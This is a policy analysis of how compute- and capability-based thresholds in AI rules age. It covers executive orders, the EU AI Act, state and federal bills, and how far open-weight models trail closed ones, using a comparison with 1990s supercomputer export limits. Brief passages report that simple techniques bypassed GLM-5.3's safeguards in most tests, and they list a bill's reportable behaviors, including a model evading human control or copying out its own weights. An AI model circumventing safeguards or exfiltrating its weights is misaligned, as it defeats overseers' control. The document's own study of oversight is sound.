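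A lower filter would still miss some dangerous models, because a developer can distill a narrow hacking skill into a very small model. Officials therefore need a way to test models below the filter when there is evidence of danger, as the European Commission can under the EU's AI Act. In the United States, officials could run such a test after a researcher reports that a small open-weight model has written a working exploit.

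Neither executive order has both steps. EO 14110 used compute to decide which companies had to report their test results, but it didn't set a level of capability at which further duties began. EO 14409 has a capability threshold, but it relies on developers to volunteer their models for testing. However good the NSA's test is, it won't identify a dangerous model if the developer doesn't volunteer it and officials can't get access some other way.

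A combined rule would also have to specify what happens when test results are unclear. OpenAI rated Astra cautiously before its release, stating that it could not rule out the Critical level. A government using the same standard would cover a model unless testers could show that it lacked the dangerous ability. That is hard to show when a cheap harness can change the result, so the rule would cover many harmless models. Covering a model only after it succeeds in a test would exclude those harmless models, but it would also miss dangerous ones whose abilities the testers failed to bring out. A cautious standard is easier to defend if coverage means more testing and better security for the weights than if it means keeping the model off the market.

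## How do rules written for one generation of models lose their effect?

Officials set a compute or capability threshold at a fixed level, but developers keep building better models. A rule based on such a threshold can lose its effect in four ways, each of which has happened since 2023. A president can revoke the rule before the models it was written for arrive. So many models can cross the threshold that it no longer singles out the most advanced ones. Dangerous models can appear below the threshold. And developers the rule doesn't apply to can match the models it covers.

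### Revoked before its target models arrived

EO 14110 had been in force for almost fifteen months when Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, and the public still knew of no model above its general threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, released that February, as the first. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4.6 × 10^26 operations. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 the same month, and Epoch AI now places it above the threshold too.

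Both companies did much of the training while the order still applied. In its forecast, Epoch assumes that a run like Grok-3's typically takes about 100 days, so xAI had probably started by November 2024. Epoch's shortest estimate for GPT-4.5 is 90 days, so OpenAI had probably started by around the same time. Both companies were therefore developing models that met the order's interim conditions.

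Outsiders don't know whether either company told the government. The Commerce Department's one known survey, in January 2024, could have covered plans for both models, but the answers are confidential. Nobody has publicly identified a model that a company reported as exceeding 10^26 operations.

Even if Trump had kept the order, the government might have missed the start of both runs, because the quarterly reporting rule was still a proposal in the autumn of 2024. The rescission removed the government's chance to ask for the rest of the information, such as how the companies were protecting the weights and how the finished models performed in red-team tests.

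A second federal rule with the same threshold also ended early. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* (2026), a commentary on access to advanced models, BIS estimated that fewer than five models worldwide exceeded the threshold. The Trump administration rescinded the broader rule containing these controls in May 2025, before it took full effect. By then at least two models above the threshold were on the market.

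A new administration ended both rules because it disagreed with the policy, not because their thresholds were out of date. It could have revoked a perfectly chosen threshold just as quickly.

### How long a compute threshold stays ahead

A short formula gives the time before the first model crosses a fixed compute threshold:

years until the first crossing = ln(k) / ln(g)

Here k is the threshold divided by the compute of today's largest model, g is the factor by which the largest training run grows each year, and ln is the natural logarithm. After t years the largest run is g^t times its present size, so it reaches the threshold when g^t = k. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the formula.

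In October 2023 the largest released model was GPT-4, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so k was 5. If training compute doubles every six months, g is 4. The result is 1.61 / 1.39, or about 1.2 years. The first model should have crossed the threshold around the end of December 2024, counting from the day Biden signed the order. Grok-3 came out in February 2025, less than two months later.

That accuracy is partly luck. GPT-4 had already been out for seven months when Biden signed the order. Counting from its release in March 2023, the formula predicts a crossing in May 2024, nine months too early. Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023, and Epoch estimates that it took 5 × 10^25 operations to train. That cut k to 2, for which the formula predicts a crossing only six months later.

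Training compute rises in steps rather than along the smooth curve the formula assumes. It grew 22-fold in the 23 months from GPT-4 to Grok-3, an average of about fivefold a year, but most of the increase came in the last step, and Grok-3 used 4.6 times the threshold. The formula can therefore predict the year in which a model will cross a threshold fairly well, but it predicts the month poorly. It also depends on knowing the size of the largest model, and a company may be training a much larger one in private.

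The table gives the years before the first crossing for other values:

| Threshold compared with the largest model | Compute doubles each year | Grows 4-fold | Grows 5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times as high | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 times | 10.0 | 5.0 | 4.3 |

Because the formula is logarithmic, even a much higher threshold delays the first crossing surprisingly little. If compute grows fourfold each year, each factor of ten adds 1.7 years. If Biden had chosen 10^27, the formula would have put the first crossing in August 2026. A threshold meant to last ten years would have had to be about a million times GPT-4's compute, and it would have covered no models in the meantime.

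A reporting rule has no effect until a developer trains or plans a model above its threshold, and it is useful only until such models are no longer unusual. Epoch's forecast counts a model as near the frontier if it used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest model. A fixed threshold therefore covers only models near the frontier until the largest run uses ten times the threshold. If the compute of the largest run grows fourfold a year, this happens 1.7 years after the first model crosses the threshold. Setting a higher threshold delays this period but doesn't lengthen it.

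### When ordinary models cross the threshold

More models have crossed the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations than have crossed the American one. GPT-4 was well above the European threshold in March 2023, when hardly any other model was. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models it estimated were over 10^25, and another 22 it thought were probably below but couldn't rule out. The 33 include video generators from OpenAI and Google and a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco.

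Far fewer models had passed 10^26. On the same list, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above that threshold. Epoch calls its Opus 4 figure of 1.5 × 10^26 speculative and thinks the true value is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so the model may be below the threshold. The list also gives GPT-4.5 only 6.4 × 10^25, about a sixth of Epoch's later estimate. Using that later estimate and including Grok 4, which Epoch also estimates to be above the threshold, four models had passed 10^26 by July 2025.

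Errors of this size are common when a developer publishes nothing. For many models, Epoch uses benchmark scores to estimate the compute that would usually produce them. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

Epoch's forecast, from May 2025, expects the number above 10^26 to grow quickly:

| By | Models above 10^26 (median) | Range across scenarios |
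|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 | Not given |
| Start of 2027 | About 30 | 10 to 80 |
| 2028 | 80 | Not given |
| 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |

Epoch produced these numbers by first projecting the largest training run from hardware spending, performance per dollar and run length. It then assumed that other models would be distributed below that maximum as they have been since 2010. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, and a $200 billion training cluster exists by 2030. In the lowest scenario, investment levels off at $30 billion per cluster, and 61 models still exceed the threshold.

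The figures leave out many models a regulator might have to count. Epoch included only "notable" models, such as those that are widely used or highly cited, and only those with their own new training run. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count as one model because the company built R1 from V3. The gap is wide further from the frontier. At least 324 models had probably exceeded 10^23 operations by the time of the forecast, but Epoch considered only 156 of them notable.

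There is also reason to think the near-term forecast was too high. About ten weeks after Epoch published it, OpenAI released GPT-5, which probably took less than 10^26 operations because the company had shifted effort to later stages of training. Epoch had warned that its forecast did not account for how such changes would affect the size of training runs. The newest models on Epoch's list of 33 date from mid-2025, and several model generations have followed, so the number of models above 10^25 operations must be higher by now. We can only guess how much higher while companies keep their compute secret.

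Understanding AI predicted in 2023 that 10^26 operations might not be "such a high bar in five or ten years". Epoch similarly expects a model trained with that much compute to be about average among notable models in 2030. Requiring only reports on average models does little direct harm, but BIS planned its reporting system for at most 15 companies. With hundreds of models to ask about, officials would need many more staff or have less time for each model, including the few that worry them.

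### Dangerous models below the threshold

The clearest recent case of a dangerous model below the compute threshold is GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from China's Z.ai.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. The company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Yet Z.ai had not done a new large training run. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the model has the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2, released in June. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as attributing every gain to later training on that base.

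Training the base model itself probably took fewer than 10^26 operations. GLM-5.3 is a mixture of experts, so it uses only some of its 700 billion parameters for each token. If it used a tenth of them, Z.ai would have needed about 240 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, compared with about 24 trillion if it had used them all. 240 trillion is several times more than any developer of open-weight models is known to have used.

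Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help, as Claude Mythos Preview could. In simulated tests, simple techniques got around its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The team works for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making unrestricted models look risky.

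Better evidence comes from Epoch AI, which has less at stake. Browser makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, so an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000 and would have required only one click from the victim.

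Benchmark scores alone would have been weaker support. noze points to the paper behind CyberGym, one of the tests Z.ai cited, in which people checked 759 crashes found by AI and confirmed nine new flaws. A crash doesn't prove that an attacker can use the error that caused it.

A capability threshold could in principle cover GLM-5.3, since tests would reveal its hacking ability, but a test result can go out of date within weeks. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a full assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026. Thirty-seven days later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which was built on the same base and was markedly better at hacking.

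A capability threshold can also miss a dangerous model because of how officials word it. GLM-5.3 could do some of what had alarmed officials about Mythos Preview, but it was not state of the art when it was released. A closed American model with the same abilities might therefore have fallen outside the August 2026 framework. The Congressional Research Service lists narrowly written criteria among the possible causes of gaps in EO 14409's coverage.

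### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Even a well-drawn threshold applies only to developers the government can reach. EO 14409 relies on companies to cooperate, mostly American ones with closed models. Its effect on attackers depends on how soon they can download an equally capable model from elsewhere.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the delay on a general index that combines many benchmarks. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model of late 2026, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, and then it drops. The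 figure of about three months therefore describes the lag on one date.

Among earlier releases, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days. On another index, Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026.

The lag appears to be longer on hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In July, the British government's testers at UK AISI reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open-weight models trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for those released in the first nine months of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched that model to a closed one from February 2026 on hacking and to one from December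 2025 on general ability.

| Source | What it measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December |
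| Raschka | General ability | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release, 177 on 3 December |

These estimates don't establish whether the gap is closing. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the leading models on hacking than in general. Estimates from later in the year showed the opposite, but each group used different tests. UK AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever measured. It cautioned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would make the same jumps. If they take longer to do so, their lag on hacking could grow for a while, which would be consistent with Barry's later figure.

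UK AISI may also have slightly underestimated open-weight models, because it did not spend time adapting its setup to get their best performance, which a determined attacker would do.

### How long a fixed capability threshold separates closed models from free ones

If officials set a threshold at the ability of one closed model, it separates closed models from freely available ones only until the freely available ones catch up. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. If freely available models trail closed ones by six to seven months on hacking, anyone should be able to download a model of similar hacking ability by March or early April 2027. UK AISI's shortest figure for the lag, four months, would move that date to early January.

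Pre-release access gives the government slightly more time. If it receives a model 30 days before anyone else, it has seven to eight months before a free equivalent arrives. For general ability, where the lag is three months, it has four months.

Past cases are consistent with a short gap between the release of a restricted model and the release of a downloadable model with comparable general capability. A Commerce Department license requirement took Claude Fable 5 off the market in June 2026. The public could download Kimi K3.1 Pro 148 days after Anthropic released Fable 5. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on Raschka's index, higher than Fable 5, which scored at least 323, though the index doesn't measure hacking specifically.

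For hacking, how long a rule keeps its effect depends on what officials count as matching a closed model. Mythos Preview took over The Last Ones, a British simulated network, in April 2026. Kimi K3 did too in July, according to a joint American and British assessment that NIST published, and Moonshot planned to release the model's weights by 27 July. A rule covering any model that could take over the network at least once would have separated closed models from freely downloadable ones for less than four months.

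But Kimi K3 succeeded in only one of ten attempts, while the best closed models managed six or seven. On average it reached step 17 of 32, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. It also failed all 41 ExploitBench tasks that required full control of the target program, while the leading models completed an average of 20. A threshold based on reliable success, or on full control, would have lasted longer.

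On 24 April, DeepSeek released the weights of its V4-Pro model for anyone to use. Six days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos Preview from about 50 organizations to about 120. *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* argues that officials could control access to Mythos but not to V4-Pro, so the restriction would work only while Mythos kept a meaningful lead.

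The argument is right about control, but Mythos's lead was larger than the timing suggests. V4-Pro did worse in UK AISI's test on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even when new. Restricting Mythos in April kept an ability from becoming widely available, though GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap within months.

Defenders can use that time if they do more than find flaws. Fasano and colleagues report that organizations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. According to the essay, over 99% of the vulnerabilities Mythos had found were still unpatched in early May. Someone has to write a fix for each one, and users have to install it. The Firefox experiment suggests that publishing a fix can also help attackers who have a good enough model.

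Once open-weight models catch up, an unchanged threshold still applies to closed models that are no more dangerous than what anyone can download, and customers may switch to the open-weight ones. Lower prices already give them a reason to switch. At advertised rates, one long attempt at a British simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Once customers switch, the government can no longer see how they use AI, because nobody monitors a model that runs on a private computer.

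### Export limits on computers

The United States faced a similar problem with fast computers, whose export it restricted during the Cold War because they helped in designing nuclear weapons, breaking codes and tracking submarines. By the early 1990s the rules measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. In early 1994, the Clinton administration raised the threshold for a supercomputer from 195 MTOPS to 1,500.

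In October 1995 the Clinton administration replaced the single limit on computer exports with separate rules for four groups of countries. Close allies could buy almost any computer, while states such as Iran and North Korea could buy almost none. Tier 3, the difficult group, included China, Russia, India and Israel. Civilian buyers there could buy computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without an individual license, and military buyers could buy computers of up to 2,000.

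Ordinary machines soon approached these levels. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, with pictures of tanks and the boast that the US government classified it as a weapon. Officials kept raising the limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3:

| Announced | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
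| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years, mostly in the last thirty months. Congress had slowed earlier increases. After an American company sold computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, a 1997 law required exporters to notify the government before selling any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. The president could raise that level only after giving Congress 180 days' notice, which Congress later cut to 60. In late 2026, open-weight models take about as long as the original notice period to catch up with the leading models at hacking.

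Officials had a theory for choosing the limits, set out in a study that the government commissioned from Stanford University researchers in 1995. A limit made sense only between two speeds. The lower was the speed of machines sold too widely to control, and the upper was the speed that important military work required. If the lower speed rose past the upper one, no limit made sense.

In 1998 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the study lacked solid evidence for its claims about which machines were uncontrollable, and that officials had not properly analyzed what countries of concern would do with faster ones. In December 2000 it called the control system ineffective, because a buyer could link many small computers, each below the limit, into a cluster that was faster than a forbidden machine. In 2002 it also faulted the administration's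 justification for raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS.

In April 2006 the government replaced the metric with adjusted peak performance, which counts only additions and multiplications on 64-bit numbers, the operations that scientific simulation needs. Each processor's speed is then multiplied by a weight of 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and were typical of specialized supercomputers, or 0.3 for others.

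The first limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, where a teraflop is a trillion operations per second. Ordinary processors had a weight of 0.3, so a machine built from them could reach 2.5 trillion operations per second before it needed a license. A machine with vector processors reached the limit at about 0.83 trillion. The new metric distinguished specialized supercomputers from racks of office servers better than the old one did, but the limit still became outdated. By 2018 officials had raised it to 29 weighted teraflops, almost 40 times the original.

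### Where the comparison with AI fails

The GAO's complaint about clusters applies well to AI. Buyers in the 1990s joined permitted computers together. Similarly, an AI developer can distill a large model into one below the threshold, or give a small model many attempts at a task. In both cases the rule measures a single computer or model, even though the danger comes from what people can assemble.

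The Tier 3 limit grew about 1.7-fold a year between 1995 and 2002, while AI training compute grows fourfold a year. A threshold set at five times the current maximum would be reached in three years at the Tier 3 rate, but in 1.2 years at the AI rate.

Operations per second were also a more consistent measure of capability than training compute has been. A computer of 7,000 MTOPS could do the same arithmetic in 2002 as in 1995, although better software made it more useful. Officials who raised the limit therefore had a reasonable idea of what the newly exempt computers could do. But a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2026 can do far more than one trained with the same amount in 2023. If officials raised a compute threshold merely to keep up with the largest training runs, they would exempt models more capable than those the original threshold was meant to cover.

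Computers are also physical objects, so a foreign laboratory in the 1990s had to obtain each fast machine it wanted, and American and Japanese companies made most of them. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, people everywhere can copy them at almost no cost. Many of the best open-weight models come from China, where an American license requirement has little force.

Export officials could also stop worrying about a computer once it was widely available. Foreign governments had built nuclear weapons with much slower machines, and restricting a computer that any shop sold mainly reduced American companies' sales. With hacking tools, wide availability can itself be the harm. When an AI model that can break into a weakly defended hospital network becomes free to download, restricting equivalent closed models achieves little, but the hospital is in more danger.

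## How can the scope of a rule be kept current?

Over time, more ordinary models cross a fixed compute threshold, and dangerous ones appear below it. Officials would have to raise the threshold to keep the rule limited to a few leading developers, but lower it to keep the rule at the same level of danger. Suppose the threshold starts at 10^26 operations, the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, and the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year. After two years, the threshold would have to be 1.6 × 10^27 operations to cover only the leading developers, or about 1.1 × 10^25 to match the original level of danger.

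No single compute threshold can serve both aims. Some lawmakers still let officials change the threshold. Others decide which models a rule covers by comparing a model with its rivals, testing what it can do, or looking at the size of the company that made it.

### Changing the number

EO 14110 gave the Commerce Department the most freedom to change a rule's scope. The department had to define and "thereafter update as needed on a regular basis" the technical conditions for reporting. It could have raised or lowered the compute threshold, or replaced it with a test of hacking ability. It had made none of these changes when Trump revoked the order.

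Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold when algorithms or hardware improve, and it can add benchmarks. It does this through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within a set period. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that the Commission would weigh seven criteria, including the model's benchmark results, the size and quality of its training data, and how many users it has.

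With these two powers, the Commission could raise the threshold to exclude ordinary models and still designate a small, dangerous one. But it has to designate models one at a time, and only after learning that they are dangerous.

California lets officials recommend a change but not make one. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier models, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must report every year on whether the law's definitions need updating, but the Legislature would have to pass a bill to change them. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a developer by regulation. Legislators removed that power to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

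SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have gone further by having an agency update the bill's definition of a covered model every year through regulation, according to the bill database LegiPlex. However, the agency could have changed only the compute figures. The final bill also limited coverage to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and only a new statute could have changed that figure.

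The cost condition would have weakened the rule as computing got cheaper. At the low rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If computing per dollar grows by 49% a year, the same amount buys 4.7 × 10^26 three years later. A developer could then have trained a model with more than four times the threshold compute and stayed outside the law.

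The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also starts from a threshold of 10^26 operations, and it counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the threshold at least every two years so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest. The review would have to take better algorithms into account, which are a reason to lower the threshold, but the official could only raise it.

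An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would allow its scope to be widened or narrowed, but would make either change difficult. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition to replace the 10^26 threshold, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, which requires the same votes and presidential signature as an ordinary law.

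### Comparing a model with the best of the day

Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI defined a frontier model as a general-purpose system near the cutting edge of performance, based on widely accepted public benchmarks or similar assessments of reasoning, science and overall ability. It set no numerical threshold. Biden signed EO 14141 in January 2025 to make federal land available for AI data centers. It similarly defined a frontier data center as one where a developer could, within a reasonable time, produce a model that roughly matched or surpassed the state of the art at the time, in performance or in compute. Trump revoked that order in July 2025.

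A definition tied to the best current model never goes out of date, since there is always a best model. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, a data center needs about four times the computing power each year to keep qualifying on compute, without any amendment to the order.

A rule that covers only models near the cutting edge stops covering a dangerous model once more capable ones exist. Claude Mythos Preview may no longer count as near the cutting edge now that GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a hardened network. But Mythos Preview can still break into weakly defended networks, as it could in April 2026, and many real networks are no better defended.

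A relative definition can also cover models that could do little harm, such as OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, which wrote passable paragraphs. Developers also find it hard to plan around such a rule, because a company may start training what it expects to be a leading model and discover at release that a competitor has overtaken it. The August 2026 framework under EO 14409 has the same weakness if it covers only "state-of-the-art" models, as reporters were told.

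The best way to keep a definition current depends on its purpose. The 2024 memorandum asked the government's AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI, to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. Officials with few testers reasonably want to test the newest models, and they lose little when older ones drop out of the definition. A duty to protect model weights from theft should continue to cover older models, because their weights remain worth stealing for as long as the models are dangerous.

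*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a related design based on what regulators know about a model. The idea comes from the Toxic Substances Control Act, which requires a license to make a "new" chemical. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of chemicals that have been made in the United States, and any substance not on it counts as new. An AI regulator could similarly keep a list of models it understands and apply extra duties to the rest.

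Under this design, a model would leave the frontier category once officials had studied it enough, even if it was still the best available. A weak but unusual model could stay in. But a well-studied model can still be dangerous, so the rule would need to impose other duties on dangerous models that leave the list. Otherwise, study alone would free them from oversight.

### Comparing a model with what anyone can download

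The January 2025 export rule on model weights combined a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations with a moving one set by the best open-weight model. A company needed a license to send a closed model's weights to most countries if the model was above the fixed threshold, unless it was less powerful than the best open-weight model. The rule did not control published weights.

The reasoning was that a license requirement achieves nothing if a foreign buyer can download a better model for free. Each stronger open-weight release would have exempted more closed models without any action by officials. The Trump administration rescinded the rule before companies had to comply, so nobody saw how this worked in practice.

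A later pair of models suggests that the difficulty would have been choosing how to compare models. Grok 4 was above the threshold, and six months after its release the open-weight Kimi K2.5 roughly matched its benchmark scores with about a hundredth of its training compute. Grok 4 would have been close to exempt if officials had compared the two by those scores, but far from exempt if they had used compute. Comparing them on hacking alone might have led to a third result.

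This design also lets foreign developers influence what American rules cover. When a Chinese company publishes a strong model, it ends the control on every weaker American model. That is acceptable for an export rule, which is meant to preserve a lead over rivals, since the lead is already gone. It makes less sense for a safety rule, because a hosted model with hundreds of millions of users can do a great deal of harm even if a few specialists could run something similar on their own machines.

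### Leaving the judgment to an official

EO 14409 uses a capability threshold that the NSA Director determines after classified tests. The Director can move it without publishing a proposal or waiting for comments, so it is probably the easiest of these thresholds to keep current. It is also the hardest for outsiders to check. If the NSA failed to update its tests for a year, the public would have no way to know.

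The AI Incident Reporting Act, a House bill from June 2026, would have officials set such a threshold in public. Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to write regulations with "capability or other thresholds" for models that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The bill contains no compute figure. It directs the Secretary to give particular weight to certain abilities and behavior, which include:

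- helping with cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure;
- helping people to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- speeding up AI research itself, when nobody has prompted the model to do so;
- evading human control or trying to copy out its own weights.

Once the Secretary designates a model, its developer would have to report any of these within seven days of learning of it. The Secretary could fine a company up to $2 million for each day of a continuing violation.

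The duty could reach old models because it depends on when the developer learns something, not when it released the model. Suppose a two-year-old model gains a new set of tools and starts producing working exploits. If the Secretary has designated it, the developer has to report within a week. Neither executive order had an equivalent. The bill also covers a company that fine-tunes someone else's model until it meets a threshold.

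However, the bill sets no schedule for revising its thresholds after the deadline for the first ones, so they could become as outdated as a compute figure. It also creates no testing program. To find out which models were above the threshold, the Secretary could demand a developer's records but would otherwise have to rely on tests by CAISI, the companies or outside researchers.

### Looking at the company

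In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, proposed regulating developers. The rules would apply to a company because of its own characteristics, such as spending $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They could then govern how the company protects its secrets, tests its models and uses them internally.

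A spending threshold avoids some of the problems with counting operations. GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, but OpenAI was still a large company when it released GPT-5. Moving work from pretraining to reinforcement learning, or from training to inference, also doesn't take a developer below a spending threshold. An accountant can check the developer's spending, and the company can usually predict it a year ahead.

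A $1 billion spending trigger would miss a small company that distills a large model or fine-tunes one that someone else has published, however dangerous the result, because either can be done for a tiny fraction of that amount. Unless lawmakers defined the spending narrowly, the trigger could also cover a large company that spends heavily on self-driving cars or advertising but has no frontier model.

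Lawmakers have so far used company size instead to narrow a compute threshold. SB 53 applies its main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The revenue figure was originally $100 million, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee says the revenue test was added to avoid burdening small startups. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft, would add a revenue threshold even to its basic category of frontier developer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

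The July text of the FRONTIER Act has three levels, and each adds to the duties of the one below:

| Level | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report when deploying a new or substantially modified model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; yearly outside audit |
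| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

No level applies until a company has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. To move up, the company must meet both financial conditions. A laboratory that had raised $20 billion from investors, spent half of it on AI and sold nothing would stay on the lowest level. The bill counts affiliates' money, so a company couldn't avoid a higher level by splitting itself into subsidiaries.

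### One model under each design

Suppose an American company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold in EO 14110. Tests show that the model is among the best in the world at hacking, though its general ability is good but not exceptional. The company plans to keep the weights private and sell access.

| Text | Is the model covered? |
|---|---|
| EO 14110's interim conditions | No |
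| EU AI Act, if sold in the EU | Yes, because it is above 10^25 |
| California's SB 53 | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | No, and officials could not lower the threshold |
| National Security Memorandum, 2024 | Doubtful, because the definition stresses general performance |
| Export rule of January 2025 | No |
| EO 14409 | Probably, if the developer submits it |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Probably, once Commerce has set its thresholds |
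| Spending trigger | Only if the company is large enough |

The AI Act would cover the model without prior testing, but only because the Act's compute threshold is low. The threshold doesn't measure hacking ability, so an equally large model that was bad at hacking would also be covered, unless its developer persuaded the Commission that it posed no systemic risk. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, it would have to designate this model individually to cover it.

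Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act would not cover the model. Sexton points out that both state laws set their threshold at 10^26 operations, and that neither includes an explicit power, like the EU's, to designate a smaller model based on its capabilities. His memo recommends a federal definition based on capability that officials could adjust with advice from CAISI.

If the developer published the weights, the August 2026 framework under EO 14409 would exclude the model, at least for now. If the developer were a startup with 50 employees, a spending trigger would not cover it. If the model stayed the same for a year while other companies released better ones, a relative definition that covered it at first would probably no longer do so, but the AI Act and a fixed capability threshold would still apply.

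Two of the designs that look best on this example, EO 14409 and the AI Incident Reporting Act, require someone to find out what the model can do. The two-step design would use a low compute threshold to select which models officials examine, but no American rule in force works that way.

### Detail in a statute or in an agency's rule

A legislature can write the details of a definition into a statute or leave them to an agency. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the trade-off. A statute is hard to pass, which gives it more democratic legitimacy and makes it harder to challenge in court, but it is just as hard to amend. An agency has more technical expertise and can change its rules more easily, but a court can strike those rules down and a new administration can withdraw them.

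An agency can still take several months to several years to change a rule. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, it normally has to publish the proposed change, take comments, respond to them, publish the final rule and wait at least 30 days. Economically significant rules also go through a White House review that typically adds months. An agency can skip steps for "good cause", as BIS did in October 2023 when it waived the 30-day wait for new limits on sales of AI chips to China. Congress can also shorten the process for a particular rule or set a deadline.

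The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* made agency definitions easier to challenge. Courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a practice known as Chevron deference. Now they decide for themselves what the statute means, and the agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

In the institute's example, Congress told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors" without fully defining "small." In 2010 the department set the range at 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower was not small. They lost in 2011 because the court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable. Today a court would choose between the two readings itself, and the manufacturers would have a better chance of winning.

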